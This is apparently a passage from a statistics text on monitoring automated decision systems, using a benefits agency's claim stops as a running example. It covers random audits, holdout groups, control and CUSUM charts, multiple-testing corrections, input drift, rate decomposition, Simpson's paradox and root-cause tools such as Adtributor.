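The benefits agency could create such a loop by training each new version of its model on the errors that staff confirm, because staff confirm errors only in claims that the software stopped. If the software never stops self-employed claimants, the agency will have no confirmed errors among them, and the next version won't be trained to stop them either. To discover this, the agency needs outcomes from claims that the software left alone, since looking more closely at the stopped claims won't reveal it.

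### Random audits

The most direct way to get those outcomes is to draw cases at random and have someone examine them thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained. With $n$ cases and an error share of $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 400 cases and a share of 14%, the margin of error is ±3.4 percentage points. The size of the caseload hardly affects the margin, so 400 cases are about as informative for a million decisions as for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

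A small random sample can greatly narrow the range of error rates that appeals leave open. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than eight in ten appeals. Based on appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere between about 6% and 99%. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 247 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians examined the sample, and they estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 19.3%, which is about 10 points wide, compared with 93 for appeals alone.

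The audit also showed that, within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the denials that conflicted with the coverage rules. Those reversals made up 2.8% of all denials.

In one of the payment denials that the same audit examined, an insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the mistake after the inspector general asked for the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

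Such work is expensive and slow. A physician had to judge medical necessity in 162 of the 430 prior authorization and payment cases, and a panel of three had to agree whenever the physician thought a service necessary. The report came out almost three years after the denials. Even with the 13.3% figure, it is unclear how many denials were improper, because the government's guidance was too vague about when insurers may apply stricter criteria of their own. The reviewers also had only the records that the insurers supplied.

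Audits are weaker when errors are rare. Suppose the benefits agency examines 400 of the 95,000 claims it kept paying and finds four it should have stopped. The estimated error rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 260 to 2,400 claims.

An audit can only establish facts that exist, such as whether a patient met the coverage rules or whether a claimant was in the country. If a lender refused an applicant, an expert cannot tell from her file whether she would have repaid the loan, because she never received it.

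### Differences between deciders

Differences between officials' decisions can sometimes supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that over many cases two judges see the same mix of people. Of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss their hearing, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss theirs. The lenient judge's results imply that if the court released everyone, between 18 and 28 of every 100 would miss their hearing, depending on what the 10 she detained would have done. The 60 people the strict judge released account for 6 of those, so between 12 and 22 of the 40 he detained, or 30% to 55%, would have missed theirs.

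The method needs random assignment, or something close to it, and judges whose release rates really differ. Chen and colleagues show that an exact answer requires a further condition, which they consider overly strong. Roughly, the difference between the judges' release rates must be unrelated to the defendants' hidden risk. Under that condition, their formula divides the difference in missed hearings by the difference in releases, which gives a missed-hearing rate of $(18-6)/(90-60) = 40\%$ for all defendants. But the rate can't be above 28%, so the condition must be false in this example. It fails because the additional people the lenient judge releases are mostly riskier. When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues give a range instead of an exact answer.

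Automation removes much of the variation that this method relies on, because one program with one cut-off applies the same rule to everyone. A cut-off that changes from month to month restores a little variation. If the benefits agency's cut-off was 0.85 in May and 0.79 in June, the June reviews provide outcomes for claims scoring between the two, which the agency would not have reviewed in May. But the claims may have changed between the two months, and nobody assigned them to a month at random.

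### Working with a range

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If a regulator's limit for wrongful denials were 5%, the skilled nursing figures would exceed it even at their lowest possible value of 17.1%, provided that the reversals were correct. If the limit were 20%, the figures would not show whether it had been exceeded.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to comparing algorithms. They warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead a regulator who has to judge whether a system is accurate enough, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They ask whether another algorithm would be more accurate for each of two groups without being less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. For one measure of accuracy and one of fairness, they provide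 a test of whether such an algorithm exists and a way to construct it when the test finds that it does. An agency could use such a result to replace its system without learning the missing outcomes. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its software and applications are still in development.

### Holdout groups and the objections to them

An organisation can also obtain the missing outcomes by setting up a holdout group. It chooses some cases at random, does not apply the system's decision to them, and records what happens. For example, a lender could approve a random 400 of the applicants that its software would refuse. If 80 of them default, the estimated default rate for refused applicants is 20%, give or take 3.9 points. If each default costs £3,000, the exercise costs £240,000, less the interest paid by the other 320 borrowers. The lender would have to repeat the exercise as its applicants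 and products change.

For the hospital, a holdout group would measure the effect of the warnings, which an audit of patient files can't do. Randomised trials of whole decision systems work on the same principle. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which data-based advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting dropout suggested little or no benefit. Without random assignment, it is harder to tell whether that system failed or whether the students it flagged would have done even worse without it.

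The main ethical objection is that people in a holdout group may suffer so that others can learn something. If the hospital suppresses a warning about a patient, that patient could die of an illness that its software had detected. Releasing a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous could harm strangers who never agreed to take part. Even a holdout that seems generous can do harm. If the benefits agency keeps paying 400 claimants whose payments it would otherwise have stopped, those who turn out to be ineligible may have to repay the money.

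Others would object to the lottery itself, since it treats two people with identical claims differently for a reason unrelated to either of them. This could cause legal problems for a public body in England, where officials have to base decisions on relevant considerations. A claimant who lost her payment could argue that a random number isn't a relevant consideration. The agency would probably have a stronger legal position if legislation allowed it to run pilots. Sometimes the law rules out a lottery entirely, as with defendants who are ineligible for bail.

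These objections are strongest when there is good evidence that the decision helps people, but such evidence is often missing. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that hospitals widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, before an outside evaluation found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Patients had been part of an experiment anyway, but without a comparison group to learn from. Once a holdout group shows a clear benefit or harm, continuing the holdout becomes hard to justify, so the organisation should decide in advance when to stop.

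A milder design is to randomise whether staff see the system's advice and let them decide every case, so nobody has to ignore a danger they know about. But this measures the effect of showing the advice, which staff may not follow. In an earlier trial that Liu, Raji and colleagues describe, caseworkers who received a tool's recommendations on programmes for job seekers largely ignored them, so the trial could provide little evidence about whether the recommendations were good.

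An organisation can also confine the lottery to cases near the cut-off. The benefits agency could stop the 4,500 highest-ranked claims as usual and draw the last 500 at random from the next 1,000. It would still stop 5,000 claims in total, and there is little reason to stop one claim in that band before another based on their ranking. The agency would learn how stopping a claim affects borderline claimants, but not how it affects the 4,500 at the top.

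## Deciding when a result is surprising enough to examine

The benefits agency's staff review every stop, so after 90 days the agency knows how all 5,000 June stops turned out. To decide whether 700 reversals justify an inquiry, the agency needs to know how many it should have expected and how much the count varies when nothing important has changed.

### What chance alone can do

If each of $n$ stops has the same probability $p$ of reversal, independently of the others, the number of reversals has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of

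$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}.$$

If 10% of 5,000 stops are expected to be reversed, the standard deviation is about 21 reversals. The actual count of 700 is 200 more than the expected 500, a difference of more than nine standard deviations.

A local office with 50 stops would average 5 reversals, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If its staff reverse 9, its rate is 18%, higher than the agency's 14%. But an office where nothing has changed will reverse 9 or more in about 6% of months, so 9 reversals is unremarkable.

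A control chart plots such results in time order, with limits on either side of the baseline, commonly three standard deviations away. For the agency, those limits are 436 and 564 reversals.

### Why real totals vary more

These limits are too narrow for most real caseloads, because the cases aren't independent. The agency's reviewers all follow the same guidance, and a postal strike would hold up evidence from thousands of claimants at once. The probability of reversal therefore moves a little from month to month for reasons that hardly deserve an inquiry. If it has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance of the total is approximately

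$$np(1-p) + n^2\tau^2.$$

With $\tau$ at one percentage point, the first term is 450 for the whole agency and the second is 2,500. Including the second term raises the standard deviation from 21 to 54, so 700 reversals are 3.7 standard deviations from the expected number instead of 9.4. For the local office, the first term is 4.5 and the second is only 0.25, so the simple formula still works. For large totals, the simple formula appears most precise but understates the standard deviation.

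Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion and measure it by the ratio of the actual variance to the variance given by the simple formula. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* reports a ratio of 4.39 in data from 41 hospitals. Several hospitals fell outside the ordinary limits, but only one still looked worse than expected after a correction.

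Ignoring overdispersion can also produce a false trend. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed how often self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads. The dispersion ratio ranged from 1.09 for Cruise to 2.99 for Pony AI. Waymo's dropout rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but once they allowed for its ratio of 2.03, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

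One correction, the Laney p′ chart, estimates the extra variation from the organisation's own history. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the formulas. Suppose the agency's last six monthly totals were 500, 565, 480, 530, 435 and 490. Their average is 500, and two of the six would have fallen outside the ordinary limits and triggered alerts. Successive totals differ by 70 on average, or 3.3 of the simple standard deviations. Dividing by 1.128, the value expected from chance alone, gives a factor of 2.9. The limits become 2.9 times as wide, at 314 and 686. All six totals now fall inside, and 700 is still just outside. These limits are rough, because the factor is estimated from only six months.

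Wider limits prevent false alarms but also make real problems easier to miss. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* therefore recommends looking first for a missing explanatory factor and using statistical correction only as a last resort. If the agency found that its totals rose and fell with the number of student claimants, it could adjust for that number and keep narrower limits.

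### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the average over a fixed past period. It is easy to explain, but the agency will treat any fault present during that period as normal.

A fixed average also doesn't account for seasonal changes. Suppose students' changes of address push the reversal rate to 12% every September. Under the ordinary limits, the resulting 600 reversals would set off an alert each year. Comparing September with the previous September avoids this, but if a feed failed last September and raised the rate to 14%, another 14% this year will look normal. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, nine of which report difficulty telling real change from seasonal variation and noise.

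The agency could instead use its model's own predictions to set the expected number of reversals. If the average score of the stopped claims is 0.90, and the score is meant to be the probability that a claim is wrong, the agency should expect staff to reverse 10% of the stops, or 500 out of 5,000. But suppose a new version is worse at finding wrong claims and gives its top 5,000 an average score of 0.86. The expected number of reversals rises to 700, staff reverse 700, and no alert goes out. A change in the scale of the scores could also cause a false alert. If the new version stops the same claims but scores them at 0.95 on average, the expected number falls to 250, and the usual 500 reversals are twice that.

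Surgery has a version of this problem. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) point out in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* that surgeons who judge some of a patient's risk factors themselves can overstate the risk, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted.

Comparable units provide another baseline. The agency could compare each local office with the rest, which would account for seasonal changes that affect them all. But the comparison would also hide a faulty software release that every office received on the same day. And units that look comparable may handle different cases. At the heart surgery centre that Steiner and colleagues studied, 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% for the centre as a whole. A chart that ignored the patients' risks showed the trainees doing significantly better than their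 colleagues, and one experienced surgeon doing worse. Both signals disappeared once the researchers adjusted for risk. The trainees had easier patients, and when serious problems arose during an operation, a consultant took over and the case counted as the consultant's.

Many organisations update their baseline as new results come in. This helps if the first estimate was poor, but Steiner and colleagues warn that small gradual changes may then go undetected. Suppose the agency compares each month with the average of the previous three, and the reversal rate rises from 10% by 0.1 points a month. Each month will exceed its baseline by about 10 reversals, well within the ordinary limit of 64. After 40 months the rate will be 14%, quite possibly without an alert. With the baseline fixed at 10%, the monthly total would pass the upper limit after about 13 months. An agency that prefers a moving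 baseline can also keep a fixed one and record a reason whenever it resets the fixed one.

### Adding up small departures

Even with a fixed baseline, a monthly limit can miss a small but persistent excess. If staff reverse 530 stops every month, no month exceeds the limit of 564, but after six months the total is 180 reversals above the baseline, or about 3.5 simple standard deviations for a six-month total.

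A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps such evidence. Manufacturers have used these charts since the 1950s. The version by Steiner and colleagues adjusts for the risk of each case, and for the agency it would work like this:

1. Before the review, estimate the probability $p$ that staff will reverse this stop if nothing has changed.
2. Choose $R$, the increase in the odds of reversal that the agency wants to detect. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, and $R=2$ means that they double. A reversal rate of 10% would become 18.2%.
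3. When the result arrives, set $y=1$ for a reversal and $y=0$ for an upheld stop, and calculate the score $w = y\ln R - \ln(1-p+Rp)$.
4. Add the score to the running total, but never let the total fall below zero: $W_t = \max(0,\, W_{t-1}+w_t)$.
5. Send an alert when $W$ reaches a set limit. After the inquiry, start again from zero.

The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is with the increased odds than with the usual ones. For $p=0.1$ and $R=2$, a reversal adds 0.598 and an upheld stop subtracts 0.095. Here are eight reviews in a row:

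| Review | Result | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upheld | −0.095 | 0 |
| 2 | Reversed | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| 3 | Upheld | −0.095 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Upheld | −0.095 | 0.407 |
| 5 | Reversed | +0.598 | 1.005 |
| 6 | Reversed | +0.598 | 1.603 |
| 7 | Upheld | −0.095 | 1.508 |
| 8 | Reversed | +0.598 | 2.105 |

A little over six upheld stops cancel one reversal. At the normal rate there are nine upheld stops for every reversal, so the total keeps returning to zero. With a limit of 3.4, three more reversals in a row would produce an alert here.

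The floor at zero prevents a good year from cancelling out a bad month. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the CUSUM with a popular surgical chart that has no floor and plots expected minus observed deaths. They simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate and inserted six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, every CUSUM was above its limit of 3.4, but only 32% of the other charts were outside theirs.

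Adjusting for $p$ makes an unexpected bad result count for more. In the surgical data, a death in the lowest risk group added 0.67, and a death in a much higher risk group added 0.26.

The agency would need this adjustment because the reversal rate is higher in earlier reviews. In a normal group, staff reverse 20% of the stops they review in the first 30 days, 7.5% of those they review in the next 30, and 3.3% of the rest. If the agency set $p$ at 10% throughout and entered the reviews in order, each month the chart would probably cross the limit of 3.4 within the first hundred or so reviews. The agency can avoid this by using a different $p$ for each 30-day period.

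The choice of $R$ matters too. When $R=2$ and $p=0.1$, the average score is zero at a reversal rate of 13.75%. At 14%, the chart therefore has almost no upward trend and reaches its limit mainly through random swings. An agency that wants to catch a rise from 10% to 14% should set $R$ at about 1.5.

### Where to put the limit

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Steiner and colleagues measure both as the average number of cases before an alert. With a limit of 4.5, their chart averaged about 9,600 operations between false alarms and took an average of 215 to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A chart of observed minus expected deaths with the same false-alarm rate took 485 to detect the same change.

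Raising the limit increases the average time between false alarms faster than the average time to detect a real change. For the agency's chart with $R=2$, raising the limit by 0.7 roughly doubles the number of stops between false alarms, but adds only about 23 stops to the time needed to detect doubled odds. *KAISEN (2026)*, which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports a similar trade-off from 48 test runs with an artificial shift. Doubling the limit reduced false alarms from 59 to 11, but the average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring windows, and the chart detected 38 of the shifts instead of 41.

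A limit that suits a surgeon may give an agency too many false alarms. The heart surgery centre took about nine years to perform 9,600 operations, while the benefits agency makes that many stops in less than two months. According to Steiner and Woodall, the limit of 3.4 gives about 1,300 cases between false alarms when the normal rate is 10%, so the agency would have nearly four false alarms a month. To have only one every five years, it would need a limit of almost 9. This calculation assumes that cases are independent. With overdispersion, false alarms will be more frequent.

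### Watching many series at once

Few organisations watch only one total. If an agency watches $m$ series and each has a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm per month, it should expect

$$m \times \alpha$$

false alarms a month. This holds even when the series are related, although related series tend to raise their false alarms together. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* notes that analysts often set $\alpha$ at 5% or 0.2%. For 100 local offices, that makes five false alarms a month or one every five months.

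The next table shows how much a stricter rule reduces the chance of detecting a real change. It assumes 100 offices with 50 independent stops each and a normal reversal rate of 10%. The last column is the probability that an office whose rate has doubled to 20% produces an alert in a given month.

| Reversals needed for an alert | False-alarm rate per office | Expected false alarms a month | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
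|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.8% | 5.8 | 69% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 56% |
| 12 | 0.32% | 0.3 | 29% |
| 14 | 0.03% | 0.03 | 11% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk among the series. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm in a month, each office gets 0.05%, as shown in the last row. Hardly any alert will be false, but an office with a doubled rate will usually go unnoticed for months.

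A less strict method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the average share of alerts that are false. The agency calculates the probability that chance alone would give each office at least as many reversals as it had, and ranks the offices from the smallest probability to the largest. If it accepts 10% false alerts, it compares the first probability with a limit of 0.1%, the second with 0.2% and so on, and sends alerts for every office down to the last one whose probability is within its limit. Suppose the four highest offices have 14, 13, 13 and 12 reversals, with probabilities of 0.03%, 0.10%, 0.10% and 0.32%. The fourth is below its limit of 0.4%, so all four get an alert. The Bonferroni correction would pick out only the first. Benjamini and Hochberg's method is the better choice for an agency that can accept investigating a few offices unnecessarily.

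The chance of a false alarm also builds up over time. A single series with a 5% false-alarm rate per month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. It sends an alert only when the average error rate since monitoring began is above the original rate by more than a set tolerance, with a margin for chance that holds at every point in time. Because it averages over the whole period, the method responds slowly to late changes. If the agency's error rate were 10% for two years and then jumped to 14%, the average would take eight months to reach 11%.

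### Inputs as an early warning

Outcomes may take months to arrive, but reviewers can check the inputs on the day of the decision. Suppose payroll data are normally missing for 5% of the agency's claims. When the feed failed, the data were missing for every claim, and a count of missing records would have shown this on 1 June, before anyone had reviewed a stop.

More general checks look for drift, which is any change in the distribution of the inputs. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a feature such as age into groups and compares each group's share in the new data, $a_i$, with its share in older reference data, $e_i$:

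$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Many organisations treat a value above 0.2 as an alarm. With ten equal groups and 50 new cases, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested the index on 30 simulated days of income records with no drift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200.

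Singh also reports that other detectors raised fewer false alarms with a Bonferroni correction but were somewhat less sensitive. But the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without the correction, so the experiment is better evidence about batch size than about the correction. It also shows that a low false-alarm rate isn't enough, because one detector hardly ever raised a false alarm but also hardly ever detected real drift.

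Even real drift is often harmless. If an advertising campaign brings in more young claimants, the age distribution will change, but the software may judge their claims as well as anyone else's. Errors can also increase when the inputs haven't changed. If a new law lets people keep their benefits during longer trips abroad, more of the decisions to stop benefits will be wrong even though the flight data looks the same. Naveed and colleagues found many sources that monitor the inputs, but only two of the 94 monitor changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

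*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels (2025)* criticises earlier drift detectors for raising alarms over harmless shifts and proposes one that provably resists such false alarms. Zhang and colleagues combine predicted outcomes with a few real ones. Suppose a second model predicts that staff will reverse 8% of the stops they haven't reviewed yet. Among 400 reviewed stops, it predicted 9% and staff reversed 14%. Adding the five-point difference to the 8% gives an estimate of 13%. The 400 must be a random sample, because the first 400 reviews to come back would include too many reversals.

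There is little evidence on how well any of this works in daily use. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live operation. Practitioners in the reviewed studies complain of false and badly prioritised alerts.

An agency can therefore use an input alert to decide which outcomes to obtain first. After the payroll failure, it could have had staff review a random sample of 100 June stops within days. At the normal rate, they would have reversed about 10, with a standard deviation of 3. If they had reversed 25, the agency would have had good reason to start an inquiry in the first week of June instead of waiting until the end of August.

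## Finding the part of the caseload where the result arose

When the benefits agency gets its alert about June, staff need to know whether the 200 extra reversals came from all kinds of stops or mainly from one. They could begin by dividing the stops by type of claimant.

| Type of claimant | Stops, normal month | Reversed | Stops, June | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,750 | 150 (4%) | 3,000 | 120 (4%) |
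| Self-employed | 1,250 | 350 (28%) | 2,000 | 580 (29%) |
| All | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 5,000 | 700 (14%) |

The reversal rate hardly changed among self-employed people or among everyone else. The overall rate rose mainly because the agency stopped more self-employed people, and its staff reverse those stops seven times as often as the others.

### Mix and rate effects

A change in an overall rate can be split into a mix effect, which comes from some groups growing and others shrinking, and a rate effect, which comes from changes in the rates within groups. To separate them, an analyst can apply the normal month's reversal rates to June's stops. With 3,000 employees at 4% and 2,000 self-employed people at 28%, she gets 680 reversals, or 13.6%, so the mix accounts for 3.6 of the 4 percentage points and the rates for 0.4.

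She could just as well change the rates first. Applying June's rates to the normal month's stops gives 10.25%, so the rates account for 0.25 points of the rise and the mix for 3.75. The results from the two orders differ by 0.15 points, or 7.5 reversals. Those reversals come from the one-point increase in the reversal rate on the 750 additional self-employed stops, so they required both changes.

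Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a formula in 1955 that takes the average of the two answers. If group $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the cases and has the rate $r_k$, the change in the overall rate $R$ from period 0 to period 1 is

$$R_1-R_0=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{r_{k1}+r_{k0}}{2}\,(s_{k1}-s_{k0})}_{\text{mix effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{s_{k1}+s_{k0}}{2}\,(r_{k1}-r_{k0})}_{\text{rate effect}}.$$

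For the agency, this gives about 3.7 points for the mix and 0.3 for the rates. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version, which gives 3.6 points for the mix, 0.25 for the rates and 0.15 for the interaction between them. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, the method needs only the groups' shares and rates, so an agency could let outsiders repeat the calculation without showing them anyone's claim.

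Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression method in 1973, which economists have often used to study pay gaps between men and women. It can handle characteristics that don't form groups, such as the number of days a claimant spent abroad. The analyst fits a line for each period, with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$, and splits the difference in average outcomes:

$$\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0=\underbrace{(\bar X_1-\bar X_0)\,\beta_0}_{\text{mix effect}}+\underbrace{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)+\bar X_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)}_{\text{rate effect}}.$$

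Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of this one, for yes-or-no outcomes and characteristics that come in categories.

The formula above uses the old slope $\beta_0$ for the mix effect, but the new slope is equally legitimate. The choice matters little for the agency, but it can reverse the conclusion in other data, as Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* They compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care in 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. The men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when the women's regression was the reference, but reduced it by 0.7 points when the men's regression was, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable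 from zero.

With linear regression, at least one of the two effects changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets, but only two of these reversals were significant at the 5% level. More flexible models did worse, with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, producing 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. The subsets all come from the same patients, so the counts don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report both directions, because averaging them can hide that they have opposite signs. Kitagawa's formula can hide this too. If June's reversal rate for the self-employed had dropped from 28% to 3%, below that of employees, the same change in mix would have added 3.6 points at the old rates and subtracted 0.15 points at the new ones.

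The split also depends on how finely the analyst divides the caseload. If the agency separated taxi drivers from builders, part of the one-point increase among the self-employed might be a change in the mix of trades. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies Kitagawa's method to jobs, usefully describes the composition effect as an accounting term.

Both methods explain a change in a rate, not its level. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race, which may help predict who is poor yet contribute almost nothing to a change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition has hardly changed. Similarly, the agency's 28% for the self-employed is part of the baseline. It may well be a long-standing fault, perhaps because self-employed people don't appear in payroll data, but no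 comparison with a normal month will reveal it.

### When the system chooses the mix

Mix accounts for 3.6 of the 4 points, but the agency's software chose the 5,000 claims, so the mix is one of its results. A hospital whose patients were older this year could reasonably discount the effect of mix, since it didn't choose their age.

Staff also need to know how many of all 100,000 claims came from each group. Suppose 12,000 came from self-employed people in both months. The agency then went from stopping 10.4% of the self-employed to stopping 16.7%, and the mix effect reflects a change in how it selects claims. If the number of self-employed claimants had instead grown to 19,200, the agency would have stopped 10.4% of them in both months. The increase would have come from the change in who was claiming, although the agency might still ask why it stops so many people whom it has to pay again.

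### Simpson's paradox

A change in the mix can move the overall rate in the opposite direction from the rate in every group. If June's reversal rates had fallen to 3.5% for employees and 27% for the self-employed, the overall rate would still have risen from 10% to 12.9%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in all or most groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The six largest departments show a similar gap when combined, but not when each is examined separately. The department counts come from *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to test an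 attribution method.

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 44.5% | 30.4% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But just over half of the men and 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) recalculated the overall admission rates as if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Kitagawa's formula divides the gap of 14.2 points into a mix effect of 17.8 points against women and a rate effect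 of 3.6 points in their favour.

Admissions staff didn't choose where women applied, so the mix effect isn't evidence that they treated women unfairly. Other questions about fairness remain, because someone decided how many places each department had. Splitting the data further, for instance by subject within each department, could change the picture again, and an analyst can't determine from the arithmetic which split is right.

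### Adtributor

The agency's staff had only one division to look at. A large organisation may record dozens of attributes, and staff can't compare them all by hand each time an alert arrives. Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Adtributor*, described an early tool for this, which Microsoft researchers built for an online advertising system. When revenue or some other total departed from its forecast, the tool looked for the attribute, and the values of that attribute, that best accounted for the difference. It used three criteria:

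- Explanatory power is the share of the total change that the chosen values account for.
- Succinctness means choosing as few values as possible.
- Surprise measures how much the values' shares of the total have changed.

In the paper's invented example, the forecast is $100 and the actual revenue is $50. The table shows the best candidates from three attributes.

| Attribute | Values chosen | Forecast | Actual | Explanatory power | Surprise |
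|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | X | $94 | $47 | 94% | 0 |
| Advertiser | A1, A3, A4 | $80 | $29 | 102% | 0.04 |
| Device type | Mobile, tablet | $50 | $1 | 98% | 0.21 |

Data centre X is the best answer on the first two criteria, because this single value accounts for 94% of the loss. But X was also expected to bring in 94% of the revenue, so it would account for 94% of the loss from anything that halved revenue everywhere. Revenue from mobile phones and tablets fell from half of the total to almost nothing, while revenue from PCs fell by only $1. One would expect this pattern if, for example, a configuration error had stopped the system from showing ads on those devices.

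To calculate surprise, the tool takes each value's forecast share $p$ and actual share $q$ of the total:

$$S=\frac12\left(p\log_2\frac{2p}{p+q}+q\log_2\frac{2q}{p+q}\right).$$

A value's surprise is zero when its share hasn't changed, as with data centre X. The tool ranks the values of each attribute by surprise and goes down the list, keeping those that explain at least 10% of the change, until the kept values together explain 67%. It then adds up the surprise of each attribute's kept values and shows staff the three attributes with the highest totals.

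Bhagwan and colleagues tested the tool on 128 alerts from two weeks in September 2013, covering 12 measures and 33 attributes. In 118 cases, one of its three suggestions exactly matched what the system's troubleshooters had found by hand, and in 81 cases it was the top suggestion. The researchers reviewed the other ten with an expert, who judged the tool right in four cases, the troubleshooters right in five, and one case unclear. Counting those four as correct gives the 95% accuracy that the paper reports. When the tool did not use surprise, its accuracy was 20%. The tool took three to five minutes for each alert, and the troubleshooters took 73 on average.

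The 95% figure is generous because it counts a correct answer in third place as a success. It also counts any mistake made by both the tool and the troubleshooters as a match, since the researchers re-examined only the cases where the two disagreed. The troubleshooters had also removed false alarms beforehand. Still, the gap between 95% and 20% is too wide for these problems to explain, and it is good evidence that looking for the biggest contributor is a poor method.

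Bhagwan and colleagues left people to identify the final cause. In one case, the tool traced a drop in the number of ads per search to queries such as "pope" and "papal election". Someone then had to recognise that a papal election was under way and that advertisers don't usually bid on those words.

### Searching several attributes at once

Adtributor examines one attribute at a time, because causes that involved several attributes were very rare in that advertising system. Such causes may be more common elsewhere. For example, a fault at a benefits agency could affect only self-employed people in one region who renewed their claim on paper, and it would be only faintly visible in the results for any one of those attributes.

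The difficulty is the number of possibilities. Kalander (2022), in *RiskLoc*, gives the formula: with $d$ attributes that have $n$ values each, there are

$$(n+1)^d-1$$

slices. Four attributes with ten values each produce 14,640. Since a fault can affect several slices at once, the correct answer could be any set of them, and the number of possible sets has more than 4,400 digits.

Later tools therefore take shortcuts. *Generic and Robust Root Cause Localization for Multi-Dimensional Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents PSqueeze, a tool that assumes a fault changes everything it affects by the same proportion. If a server failure in Beijing halves the orders there, it should halve them for customers of every internet provider in the city. PSqueeze groups the smallest slices into clusters with similar proportional changes, then looks for a short description that fits each cluster.

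In one case the researchers describe, a bank's staff spent two hours trying to find out why calls between its programs were failing. They gave up and restored the previous version of the whole system, which worked, then spent another two hours finding the faulty component. When the researchers later ran PSqueeze on the same logs, it identified that component within seconds. Such cases are encouraging, but the researchers chose them and already knew the answers.

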